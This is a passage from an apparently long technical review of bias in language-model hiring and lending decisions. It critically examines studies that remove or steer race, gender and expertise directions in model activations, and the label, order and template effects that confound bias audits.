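| Original margin | 0.40 (Yes) | −0.60 (No) |
| Edited activation | (6.60, 1.80) | (4.68, 3.24) |
| New position along u | 5.4 | 5.4 |
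| New margin | −0.16 (No) | −0.21 (No) |

The edit reduces the difference between the margins from 1.00 to 0.05. Some difference remains because whitening made u point in a slightly different direction from (6, 4). The model now treats both applicants alike by rejecting both, and nothing in the procedure prevents such levelling down.

In the real models, the edit typically cut the gaps to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The table shows its side effects in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

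| Model | Change in MMLU score | Change in acceptance rate, simple prompt | Change in acceptance rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias, but that seems unlikely to explain the full increase for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall acceptance rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap would add another 6. The rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably also raised it for other reasons.

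The edit also worked on résumés that signalled race without a name. The researchers added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, and the edit greatly reduced the gap. A college also signals prestige and social background, but the researchers had derived the race direction from prompts unrelated to these colleges, so the edit's success suggests that much of the gap depended on the same racial signal that a name provides.

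### Removing features instead of a direction

Shan and Mueller (2025) asked in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* whether a model can lose its stereotypes and still recognise which group a name suggests. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of active features that people can try to interpret. They ablated features in Gemma-2-9B by setting them to zero while the model ran.

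The model received lists of eight names or professions and had to write a label after each one, such as "Asian" after "Ming" or "White" after "editor". For names, Shan and Mueller measured accuracy. For professions, they measured how far the labels departed from an equal split between groups, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ P(c) · log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of a profession's labels that went to group c, and R(c) is the share in an equal split. The result is zero when P and R match and grows as the labels become more uneven. This measures association bias, because labelling the word "janitor" is not a decision about a person.

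They chose which features to ablate in two main ways. *Attribution* looks for features that affect the answer:

effect of feature f = log p(answer) − log p(answer when f is set to zero)

Testing every feature separately would take too long, so they estimated these effects from gradients. For *correlation*, they looked for features that tend to be active when a particular group is present, whether or not those features affect the answer. In each case, they ablated the top 100 features per layer. The table shows the results for race.

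| Task used to find the features | Selection method | Accuracy on names | Profession bias (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | – | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |

Attribution worked better for race. Using features from the name task, it cut profession bias by 34% and lowered accuracy on names by only two points. For gender, it cut bias by 6%, and accuracy rose slightly. Choosing features by correlation could make stereotyping worse, probably because a feature that detects a group may play no part in the stereotype and may be useful for something else.

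Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. Another explanation is that names provide stronger evidence than professions. If "Ming" gives "Asian" a large lead over the other labels and "engineer" gives "Asian" a small lead, weakening a single shared mechanism could change the label for "engineer" without changing the label for "Ming". Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing names and professions that start with equally large leads.

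Surprisingly, the most influential features responded to dates, numbers, technical language and programming syntax, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a proxy for competence, which it associates with certain groups. But the task required a rigidly formatted list, and these features might simply help the model produce one. Ablating the attribution features raised perplexity, a measure of the output's irregularity computed with another language model, by an average of 30%.

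For education, attribution had the opposite effect. The model had to state the level of education for each profession, and Shan and Mueller compared its answers with US labour statistics. Attribution increased the divergence between the two by 75.5%, from 1.692 to 2.969, because the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for many professions, which the researchers call *prior collapse*. Before the ablation, it labelled teachers "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25% of the time. Afterwards, it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, the share of "Bachelor" rose from 25% to 86%.

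A likely reason is that the influential features included real knowledge about what each job requires, so without them the model gave its most common answer. Removing the correlation features instead of the influential ones cut the divergence by 31%. That result needs some caution, because divergence can also fall when answers merely become more varied. After the correlation features were removed, the model labelled teachers "High school" 12% of the time, which it had not done before.

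The evidence for gender is stronger because it comes from a test with known correct answers. In Winogender, the model has to work out whom a pronoun in a sentence refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype about an occupation, attribution ablation raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the whole test also rose, from 78.5% to 81.4%, so the model had not just become more random. However, ablating the correlation features improved accuracy nearly as much, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to a mechanism that only attribution can find.

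The race results also depended on the prompt format. When the model had to write the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation lowered accuracy on names and increased racial bias.

### A race subspace that rarely transfers

A model may represent race along more than one direction. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for a race *subspace*, a set of many directions, in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models made admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White.

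The researchers trained a subspace so that swapping its contents between two applicants would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. If h is one applicant's activation and s is the other's, the swap produces

h′ = P⊥h + Ps

where P keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions. In up to 85% of test cases, swapping its contents gave the same decision as swapping the names.

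To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average across races. They scored bias from 0 to 50 by how much decisions varied when only the race suggested by the applicant's name changed. Gemma's score fell from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions (57%) and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring (38%). In Llama, the method reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

Deleting the subspace altogether was riskier. In admissions, it cut Gemma's bias score to 2.60, but in hiring it made the model reject everyone. Deleting a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks, which brought its bias score to zero.

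Nguyen and Tan next tested whether a subspace from the admissions task would work elsewhere. It reduced the bias score in hiring from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a random subspace at the same layer reduced it to 3.95 and kept the acceptance rate at a similar level. Most of the apparent transfer may therefore have had little to do with race. When they changed the admissions profile from a paragraph to a bulleted list, averaging race cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When they stated the applicant's race, averaging reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire activation did almost as well.

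### One shared direction or several mechanisms?

If a model had one general representation of race, removing it should reduce bias for any prompt and any clue to race. Karvonen and Marks's results come closest to this. Removing a direction learned from synthetic prompts reduced bias for real résumés, several company contexts and college affiliations. But Nguyen and Tan's race subspace mostly failed to transfer, and Shan and Mueller needed different features for different kinds of bias.

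Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, provide some further evidence that models infer a person's group through several mechanisms. They studied how three models respond to clinical notes that either state a patient's race or mention only a language or country. The neurons involved in the two cases partly overlapped. Explicit statements involved neurons linked to words such as "Asian", and indirect clues those linked to places such as Vietnam or Moscow.

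The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from indirect clues. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. When the researchers reversed the activity of neurons linked to explicit race words, none of the patients they tested kept the original wrong label. Doing the same to neurons linked to indirect clues left some of these errors, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. But the neurons were in the last four layers, where many neurons directly raise the probability of particular words. Suppressing those that promote "Asian" will make that answer less likely, however the model inferred the patient's race.

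*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and finds that the conclusions depend on which clue researchers use. This fits the idea that several mechanisms are involved, but the clues also carry different information. A dialect may suggest education or region as well as race, so two clues could have different effects even if the model represented race in only one way.

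The conflicting results don't rule out a shared direction, because the studies differ in too many ways. Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, at every layer and token, while Nguyen and Tan edited models with two or three billion parameters, at the last token of one layer. A larger model may have a more general representation of race, and editing every layer can catch a signal that moves around the network. A difference between group averages may also generalise better than a subspace trained on one task's decisions, because the subspace can pick up details specific to that task.

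A model could also recognise a group in a fairly general way and then use that information differently in each task. Removing the information throughout the network would stop all of these uses, whereas an edit at one later point might stop only one. This would explain most of the results, though not why Nguyen and Tan's method failed when only the layout of the prompt changed. A fairer comparison would derive separate directions from names, colleges, languages and explicit labels in the same model, then test whether removing each direction also removes the gaps caused by the other cues.

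### What removal proves about cause

If removing a signal closes a gap, researchers can conclude that the signal caused the gap only if the edit did nothing else that could have closed it. Gemma 2B had no gap when it rejected everyone, and an edit that made a model accept nearly everyone would hide a gap through the threshold effect. Researchers therefore need to report the edited model's acceptance rates and general ability, and to compare their edit with equally large edits in random directions.

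Even a clean result may not show where the model stores the information. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, an older model. A standard method had identified 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens, as especially important for truthful answers. Training the best possible edit at those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did. Editing 16 randomly chosen heads in the same way often worked just as well. When Wang and Veitch edited single heads, five of the 24 they tried were each enough. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit in one place doesn't rule out making the same change elsewhere.

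This problem is most serious when researchers train an edit to produce the result they want, because the training may find any edit that changes the decision. Nguyen and Tan, for example, trained their subspace to reproduce the effect of a different name. Karvonen and Marks calculated their directions from average differences between groups, without using any hiring decisions. If moving activations along those directions closes the hiring gap, that is better evidence that the gap depended on group information. The directions could still contain information besides race or gender, such as how common a name is or what income it suggests.

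If an edit meant to remove the group signal doesn't reduce the bias, the signal may still be the cause, because the edit may have missed part of it or other components may have taken over. A successful removal doesn't show whether the model learned to favour a group in pretraining or in post-training, because editing a finished model can block a preference from either source. Repeating the edit on matched pretrained and instruction-tuned models would help distinguish the two, provided the pretrained model responds to qualifications well enough for a gap between groups to be meaningful.

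## Fair decisions with biased internal representations

When a model's decisions differ between groups, researchers can remove the group signal and see whether the gap closes. A model that passes a matched-pair test has no gap to close. It may have no link between the group and the decision, the link may be too weak to change decisions, or another part of the network may cancel it out.

An internal representation is biased only if it connects a demographic group to something like creditworthiness or competence. A demographic direction alone doesn't show such a connection, because even a perfectly fair model has different activations for different names.

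### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for such a connection in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B. On 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications, the model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The threshold effect is unlikely to explain these similar rates, because the margins between "approve" and "deny" also showed no significant racial difference.

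The researchers then calculated a demographic direction at each layer *l* from the final-token activations h of all N pairs:

μₗ = (1/N) Σ (hₗ for the Black name − hₗ for the White name)

The length of this vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal through most of the network and then removes it in a final "fail-safe" step.

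The average difference was about 1% as large as a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers it grew roughly in proportion to the activations themselves. The final drop may be due to rescaling. Gemma rescales its activations just before it computes the logits, and the software library that the researchers used normally returns the last layer's activations after this step. A much shorter vector there doesn't necessarily mean that the model has removed the information.

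### Steering the mortgage decisions

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model with multiples of it:

h′ = h + d · α · μₗ

Setting d to +1 steers an application towards the Black average, and −1 steers it towards the White average. The strength α ranged from 0 to 40. An ordinary change of name corresponds to a strength of about 1, but the lowest nonzero strength tested was 5.

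They used 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names, and planned four conditions.

| Condition | Original decision | Name | Steered towards | Change tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | White | Black average | Approve to deny |
| 2 | Approve | Black | White average | Approve to deny |
| 3 | Deny | White | Black average | Deny to approve |
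| 4 | Deny | Black | White average | Deny to approve |

Only condition 1 had a large effect. In layers 18 to 24, a strength of 40 turned almost all of the 32 approvals into denials, while steering in early or late layers did little. The other conditions changed far fewer decisions. (The paper is inconsistent about condition 2: its table specifies approved applications, but its results section describes denied ones.)

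Tripathy and Buckmann call this an asymmetric bias because they expected conditions 1 and 2 to give similar results if the model treated the groups symmetrically. But a simple linear effect would not make those conditions match. If adding μ lowers the margin, subtracting μ raises it, so approved applicants steered towards the White average would stay approved, and denied applicants steered towards the Black average would stay denied.

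The weak effect in condition 4 is surprising, because a higher margin should have turned denials into approvals. The threshold effect could again be the cause, if the denied applicants started further from the cutoff. Comparing changes in margin, instead of the share of reversed decisions, would show whether the asymmetry is real.

Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups at similar rates, but steering mainly reversed decisions about applicants with Black names, the opposite of the asymmetry in Gemma. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore not a general feature of instruction-tuned models. Steering Qwen also worked best in later layers rather than middle ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 50%, so the reversals were not reliable evidence about lending decisions.

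### Testing what the vector contains

Steering Gemma's late layers had little effect, even though the average difference vector was longest there. To test whether the late difference was noise, Tripathy and Buckmann took the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at a strength of 10, while layer 24's own vector reversed almost all of them only at a strength of 40.

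This is reasonable evidence that the vector from layer 46 contains something relevant to the decision, but it doesn't show that the signal became more potent. That vector is longer than the one from layer 24, so it can have a larger effect when both are multiplied by 10. The paper does not report a comparison with vectors of equal length.

Their placebo tests, which repeated the analysis on pairs of names from the same racial group, have a similar weakness. The average differences were much smaller, both in absolute terms and relative to the activations, so a change of name alone doesn't produce such a large average difference. Steering with these smaller differences also reversed far fewer decisions. But a shorter vector gives a weaker push at the same strength, so the steering results don't establish that race made the original vector effective.

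The researchers also failed to trace the difference to particular features. They applied sparse autoencoders at four layers and ranked the features by how strongly each varied with race, after controlling for the financial details. None of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information is spread over many features, or that the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, were too small to isolate it. The vector may also partly reflect other differences between the two lists of 15 names, such as how common the names are.

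They also found that adversarial prompts and fine-tuning could break the model's equal treatment of the two groups.

### A representation of expertise

Fuentes and Mueller took a different approach. Instead of comparing two demographic groups, they looked for a model's representation of how expert a person is. They wrote sentences that mentioned no profession or group, some from an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and some from a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). Subtracting the average activation for the novice sentences from the average for the expert ones gave an expertise vector, e. They scored each new prompt by how far its final activation h lay along this direction:

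E = h · e / ‖e‖

They first tested whether the vector affected free text. Three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, answered work-related questions from 20 professions. Fuentes and Mueller measured the reading level of the answers as the average of two standard formulas. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

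An answer with 15 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores 9.1, which corresponds to ninth grade in the US. The other formula also counts words that fourth graders would not know. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, adding the expertise vector raised the reading level of the answers, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

They then applied the same vector to hiring decisions about the 111 IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study. The table shows the share of candidates each model hired.

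| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

This design bears on whether biased decisions and biased text can share a cause, because changing one internal variable affected both. If a name lowered the model's estimate of a person's expertise, the model might reject that person more often as an applicant and also give them simpler answers as a user.

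Fuentes and Mueller did not show that chain from a demographic cue through the expertise score to both outputs. The model wrote the text to answer a user, not to assess an applicant. The vector may also represent something broader than expertise, because vectors for many other desirable traits pointed in similar directions, and steering Llama-3-8B towards collaboration or adaptability made it hire everyone.

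### Do demographics change the expertise score?

To test for bias, Fuentes and Mueller added a phrase such as "I'm a woman" to the work-related questions. Their abstract states that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence the model's representation of expertise, even when its behaviour shows no disparity. However, the caption of their main results figure reports no significant differences by gender or race.

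The main text does describe some racial differences. For example, Gemma-2-2B had higher expertise scores for users who said they were White or Black than for those who said they were Hispanic or Asian. Differences were larger within particular professions, but with 20 professions and several groups, some differences would arise by chance.

The hiring-task results are no stronger. The main text states that the internal signals differ between groups, but the appendix reports no significant differences in hiring rates or expertise scores. In Gemma-2-2B, the average expertise score ranged only from 34.91 for White women to 35.07 for White men. The steering experiments are therefore much better evidence that the expertise vector can influence outputs than that race or gender changes the score.

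The evidence is clearer for socioeconomic status, but that bias was visible in the models' answers. In most professions, users who said they had a high income got answers at a higher reading level than users who said they had a low income. The expertise score may not explain this gap in every model. In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had relatively high expertise scores, which should have raised the reading level of their answers.

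### What steering can prove

A successful steering experiment can mislead, because a vector that changes a model's decisions may not explain the decisions it makes without steering. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Without steering, however, the candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so its ordinary decisions did not seem to follow the vector.

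The size of the added vector also matters. In the mortgage study, the average difference at layer 24 was about 1% as large as the activation, so a strength of 40 added a vector about 40% as large as the activation. Suppose this lowers an applicant's margin from 2 to 0. If the effect is proportional to strength, an ordinary change of name (a strength of 1) would lower the margin by only 0.05 and the probability of approval from 88.1% to 87.5%. That would reverse the decision only for an applicant almost exactly at the cutoff. The model would then have a weak bias rather than a strong but suppressed one.

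The effect might also not be proportional. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common ways of editing activations often move them outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers don't respond to the unusual part, but misleading if the edit activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses.

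Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to about seven billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the normal test prompts. The researchers trained edits to reverse the model's choice between "he" and "she". With the three kinds of pathway that pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the planted pathway.

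Simple average differences, like those in the mortgage and expertise studies, did much better. In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen added the average difference between two kinds of prompt, multiplied by up to five. At most 0.2% of the successful edits depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is somewhat reassuring about steering, but their test almost always missed pathways that used unusual combinations of normal values. It also covered only simple grammatical tasks and strengths much lower than the 40 used in the mortgage study.

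Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, give more reason for doubt. They steered a Llama model to translate English into Spanish and a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense. They first gave each model a prompt whose worked examples had wrong answers. As a benchmark, they copied in the activations from a prompt with correct examples, at a chosen layer and every later one. The table shows the effect of smaller edits at the chosen layer, as a share of the benchmark effect.

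| Edit at one layer | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at full strength | 82% | 54% |
| Same vector, reduced to the size of the natural change | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Activation copied from the correct prompt | −1.5% | 1.4% |

At full strength, the steering vectors were 26 times as long as the natural change in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. They changed the answers without reproducing what normally happened at that layer. Still, a model may use the information even if a vector of natural length has only a weak effect, because other tokens or later layers may also carry that information.

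An edit can give stronger evidence when it has a specific later effect. Shih and colleagues trained another model to track the state of a puzzle after each move, then edited its activation to represent a different state. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one puzzle and 91% in another. This result is much harder to explain as a general push towards one answer.

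### The authors' replies, and a better control

Tripathy and Buckmann rely on the placebo and late-layer tests to answer the charge that they steered with noise. Also, their main claim is that the signal could cause unequal approvals, not that it already does. A hidden link that has no effect in the original test could still matter if a new prompt or further training activated it.

Fuentes and Mueller chose their steering strengths by weighing the change in reading level against perplexity, to avoid making the text too irregular. They also checked decisions made without steering. In the two Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher average expertise scores than rejected ones, as one would expect if the models used this information. The difference was small (35.07 against 34.84 in Gemma-2-2B) and could also come from other qualities the accepted candidates shared.

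A better control for the mortgage study would use changes of natural size. For each of the 1,500 matched pairs, researchers could take the application with a White name and replace its activation at layer 24 with the one from the application with a Black name. They could then measure the average change in the margin, not just the number of reversed decisions. If the margin fell, even though changing the name in the prompt had no effect on average, another route through the network would have to be cancelling the difference, which would be evidence of suppression.

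The comparison vectors should have the same length as the racial difference, and random vectors alone are not enough. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, a random vector produced 18% of the benchmark effect, while the vector meant for the task produced 54%. Three vectors built from real prompts produced more than either, at 61% to 67%. For mortgages, researchers could use the average difference between applications from two counties, or between two lists of names from the same racial group.

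### Has post-training suppressed the bias or removed it?

There is less doubt that a model uses a racial signal when its ordinary decisions already differ by race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) tested five open models from 2024 on simple loan prompts that stated the applicant's race. At low credit scores, Mistral 7B set higher interest rates for Black applicants, although it was also more confident about approving them. Steering against the racial signal cut the gaps in loan terms by about a third on average and by up to 70%. Equal treatment in Gemma-3-12B therefore doesn't carry over to lending prompts in general.

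Unfair outputs can also differ from a model's hidden associations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. When a worker's gender was unclear, the models' internal representations associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, but some or most of the models answered "male" when forced to choose. The pretrained versions already had this asymmetry, and post-training made it stronger.

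*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) argues that post-training suppresses stereotypes mainly in tasks that resemble a bias test. Other tasks can still reveal them, much as implicit association tests can reveal a bias that direct questions miss. As part of its evidence, the paper reports that Grok-4.1 gave stereotyped answers in all tasks, while models with more safety training did so only in some. But models from different companies also differ in their pretraining text and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

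A matched comparison for mortgages is difficult because the pretrained version of Gemma-3-12B approved everyone, so its decisions had no racial gap for post-training to suppress. Researchers could still compare the natural-size change in margin in both versions. If the pretrained version had a racial difference in its margins and the instruction-tuned version did not, they could copy activations between the two to test whether post-training had removed the link or added something that cancels it.

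## Disparities caused by answer format, errors and feedback

A model can produce unequal outcomes between groups without having learned a stereotype about them. It may be biased toward one answer label, misread a question, change its answer because of an irrelevant change in wording, or draw conclusions from its own earlier choices. Removing a demographic direction or rebalancing the training text would not fix these problems.

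### A preference for one label

Models often lean towards one answer token whatever the question. In an extreme case, the pretrained Gemma-3-12B approved every mortgage application because its logit for "A" was higher. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on yes/no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer, and found a moderate lean towards "No". On one set of reading questions, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer about 91% of the time. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones usually leaned less. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly prefer "Yes" and others "No".

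If a preference for "No" lowers every margin by the same amount, it can't separate the two applicants in a matched pair, but it can still create a gap in approval rates between groups in an ordinary pool. Suppose a model would approve 60 of 100 applicants in each group, but 10 of those approved in group *a* and 25 in group *b* have margins between 0 and 0.5. Lowering every margin by 0.5 cuts approvals to 50 in group *a* and 35 in group *b*.

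An auditor can detect this by swapping the labels. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) keeps a statement fixed, switches which of "A" and "B" means "true", and measures how much the probability of the same answer changes. If a gap in loan approvals shrinks or reverses after the swap, it depends at least partly on the label. A gap caused by a stereotype would disadvantage the same group under either mapping.

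Bhatt and Ivanova correct the preference by measuring each label's average log probability on 100 questions with balanced answers, then subtracting it from later results. On the reading questions, this raised Llama's accuracy from 59% to 88%. But when they reused the correction with a different prompt or model, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases. An employer using this method would also need 100 applicants for whom the right decision is known. An older method doesn't require known answers. It replaces the question with "N/A" and measures which label the model still favors, but it lowered Llama's accuracy on four-choice questions by about 10 to 14 points.

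### The order of the candidates

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He used 700 job descriptions from 70 professions and gave each model every pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second.

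The models also chose women 56.9% of the time. Order can't explain that result, because the swap put each gender first equally often. But labels created an apparent gender gap in a later experiment. Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". This hid the candidates' gender, yet the models chose the men 52.3% of the time. The gap disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between men and women.

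The order of candidates can cause a real disparity if an employer's system tends to list one group first. Suppose the model compares one man and one woman at a time and picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time, regardless of gender. If the man comes first in 70% of pairs, perhaps because men apply earlier, the model picks the man in 0.7 × 63.5% + 0.3 × 36.5% = 55.4% of comparisons.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, separated order from preference with simple algebra. They asked three models to compare AI-written answers and scored each verdict from −2 to +2 in favour of whichever answer was in slot A. If q is the preference for a particular answer and b is the preference for slot A, the two orders give

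v₁ = q + b

v₂ = −q + b

so q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2 and b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2. In a hiring test with equally qualified candidates, a preference for women would appear in q and an order effect in b. The average value of b was −0.33 for the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which favoured slot B, and +0.89 for Nemotron, which favoured slot A. When the researchers compared each pair only once, in listing order, DeepSeek selected the last of four answers 44.6% of the time and Nemotron selected the first 67.5% of the time. Chance would give 25%.

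A single value of b may not fit every candidate. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two résumés when both were very strong and the second when they were weaker. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed their judgements depending on whether a man or a woman came first, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the profession. Human participants showed no significant order effect. An auditor should therefore test both orders for every pair instead of subtracting an average.

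Researchers disagree about whether order effects matter. *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model uses them to express indifference when it has to choose, and that they become rarer as models grow. If so, order only breaks ties. Yin and colleagues show how order could also hide a preference. For example, a model might value candidate *a* at 5.0 and candidate *b* at 5.1, and add 0.2 to whoever comes first. It would always pick the first candidate, so it would look indifferent. With random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first candidate's value, it would pick *b* 62.5% of the time over both orders.

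Yin and colleagues looked for such preferences by sampling at a temperature of 1. In one case, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other, although the order of the résumés had decided the result at a temperature of 0. Their study used small models, but order also affects larger ones. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the models had to pick a winner.

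### Unnatural templates

Many bias tests insert a group word into a fixed sentence, so that a definition of "a cartoonist" becomes a definition of "a White cartoonist". Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, filled three sets of templates with six racial and ethnic groups. They had models label each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and calculated

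gap for a group = its false negative-sentiment rate − the average of this rate across groups

where the rate is the share of positive or neutral sentences that the model wrongly labels negative.

On one set of templates, most of the ten fine-tuned models had a gap significantly above zero for text about White people. All ten also misclassified White-associated sentences as positive less often than average. The pattern was weaker on the other two sets. Taken at face value, it suggests that the models are biased against White people.

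Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this and propose *markedness* as the explanation. Writers tend to mention race when a person departs from an assumed default, so in English web text they often specify that a president is Black but rarely that one is White. A template that spells out "White" is therefore unusual, and a model may make more mistakes on it.

They tested whether fine-tuning had caused the pattern by repeating the task with prompts alone. A similar pattern appeared in most settings, so the cause probably lies in the pretrained models, the templates or both. They also found similar irregularities for default groups in gender and sexuality. This fits their hypothesis, but a direct test would require training a model from scratch on text that mentions every group's race consistently, which they leave to future work because of the cost.

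Markedness doesn't explain why text about African Americans often had a similar gap, since writers do mention their race. That gap could reflect an ordinary stereotype. It's also possible that web text calls people "White" mainly when it discusses racism or racial conflict. The model would then have a real negative association with the word "White" rather than with White people.

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", although "a CEO" may suggest a mixture of groups. Researchers could also signal race with names. A stereotype about White people should appear with both the adjective and typically White names, so if only the adjective attracts negative labels, the adjective is the problem. Stating race outright could have the same effect in audits such as Wang, Shen and Thaler's hiring test. It can't fully explain the advantage for Black candidates, however,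 because several audits that used only names found one too.

### Errors that look like stereotypes

A model that is bad at a task will sometimes give a stereotyped answer by accident. In *Biased or Flawed?*, Jha, Kabra and Reddy (2024) examined this in five models that are now very old, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used nationality questions from BBQ, a reading test for stereotypes. In one question, the writer receives emails from a Nigerian man and a Slovak man, and the model has to say who was running a scam. The passage doesn't reveal this, so the correct answer is "Not in background".

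The models answered at most 8% of such ambiguous questions correctly, yet their answers followed a known stereotype only 18.5% of the time on average. Llama 2 7B, for example, blamed the Slovak man. The models also recognised only 5% to 32% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD-v2, a general reading test, and did about as badly whether or not the questions involved regional identity.

Jha and colleagues then trained models on general reading questions, some of which had no answer in the passage. The average rate of stereotyped answers across models fell to 1.6%, and Llama 2 7B's score on the ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 8% to 83%. But its score on questions with a clear answer fell from 82% to 69%, so it may have learned to answer "Not in background" too readily.

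These results show that poor comprehension contributed to the stereotyped answers, but 18.5% is weaker evidence against bias than it seems, because the measure doesn't separate answers that contradict a stereotype from other non-stereotyped answers. If 18 of 100 errors follow the stereotype, the model appears to be guessing when another 18 contradict it, but leans clearly towards the stereotype when only 4 do. Training a model to abstain could also keep a stereotype out of its answers without weakening the association.

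Errors can also affect decisions if a model reads one group's applications less accurately, perhaps because of a dialect or unfamiliar foreign qualifications. Suppose each group has 60 qualified and 40 unqualified applicants, and the model gets 5% of its decisions wrong in group *a* and 20% in group *b*.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people approved | 57 of 60 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
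| Unqualified people approved | 2 of 40 (5%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone approved | 59 of 100 | 56 of 100 |

The equal opportunity gap is 15 percentage points, but the demographic parity gap is only 3, because unqualified people in group *b* benefit from the errors. A stereotype against group *b* would instead lower approval rates for both its qualified and unqualified members. The two causes also produce different results in a matched-pair test. If the model struggles with a foreign qualification, changing only the applicant's name should not change the decision.

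### Instability across prompts

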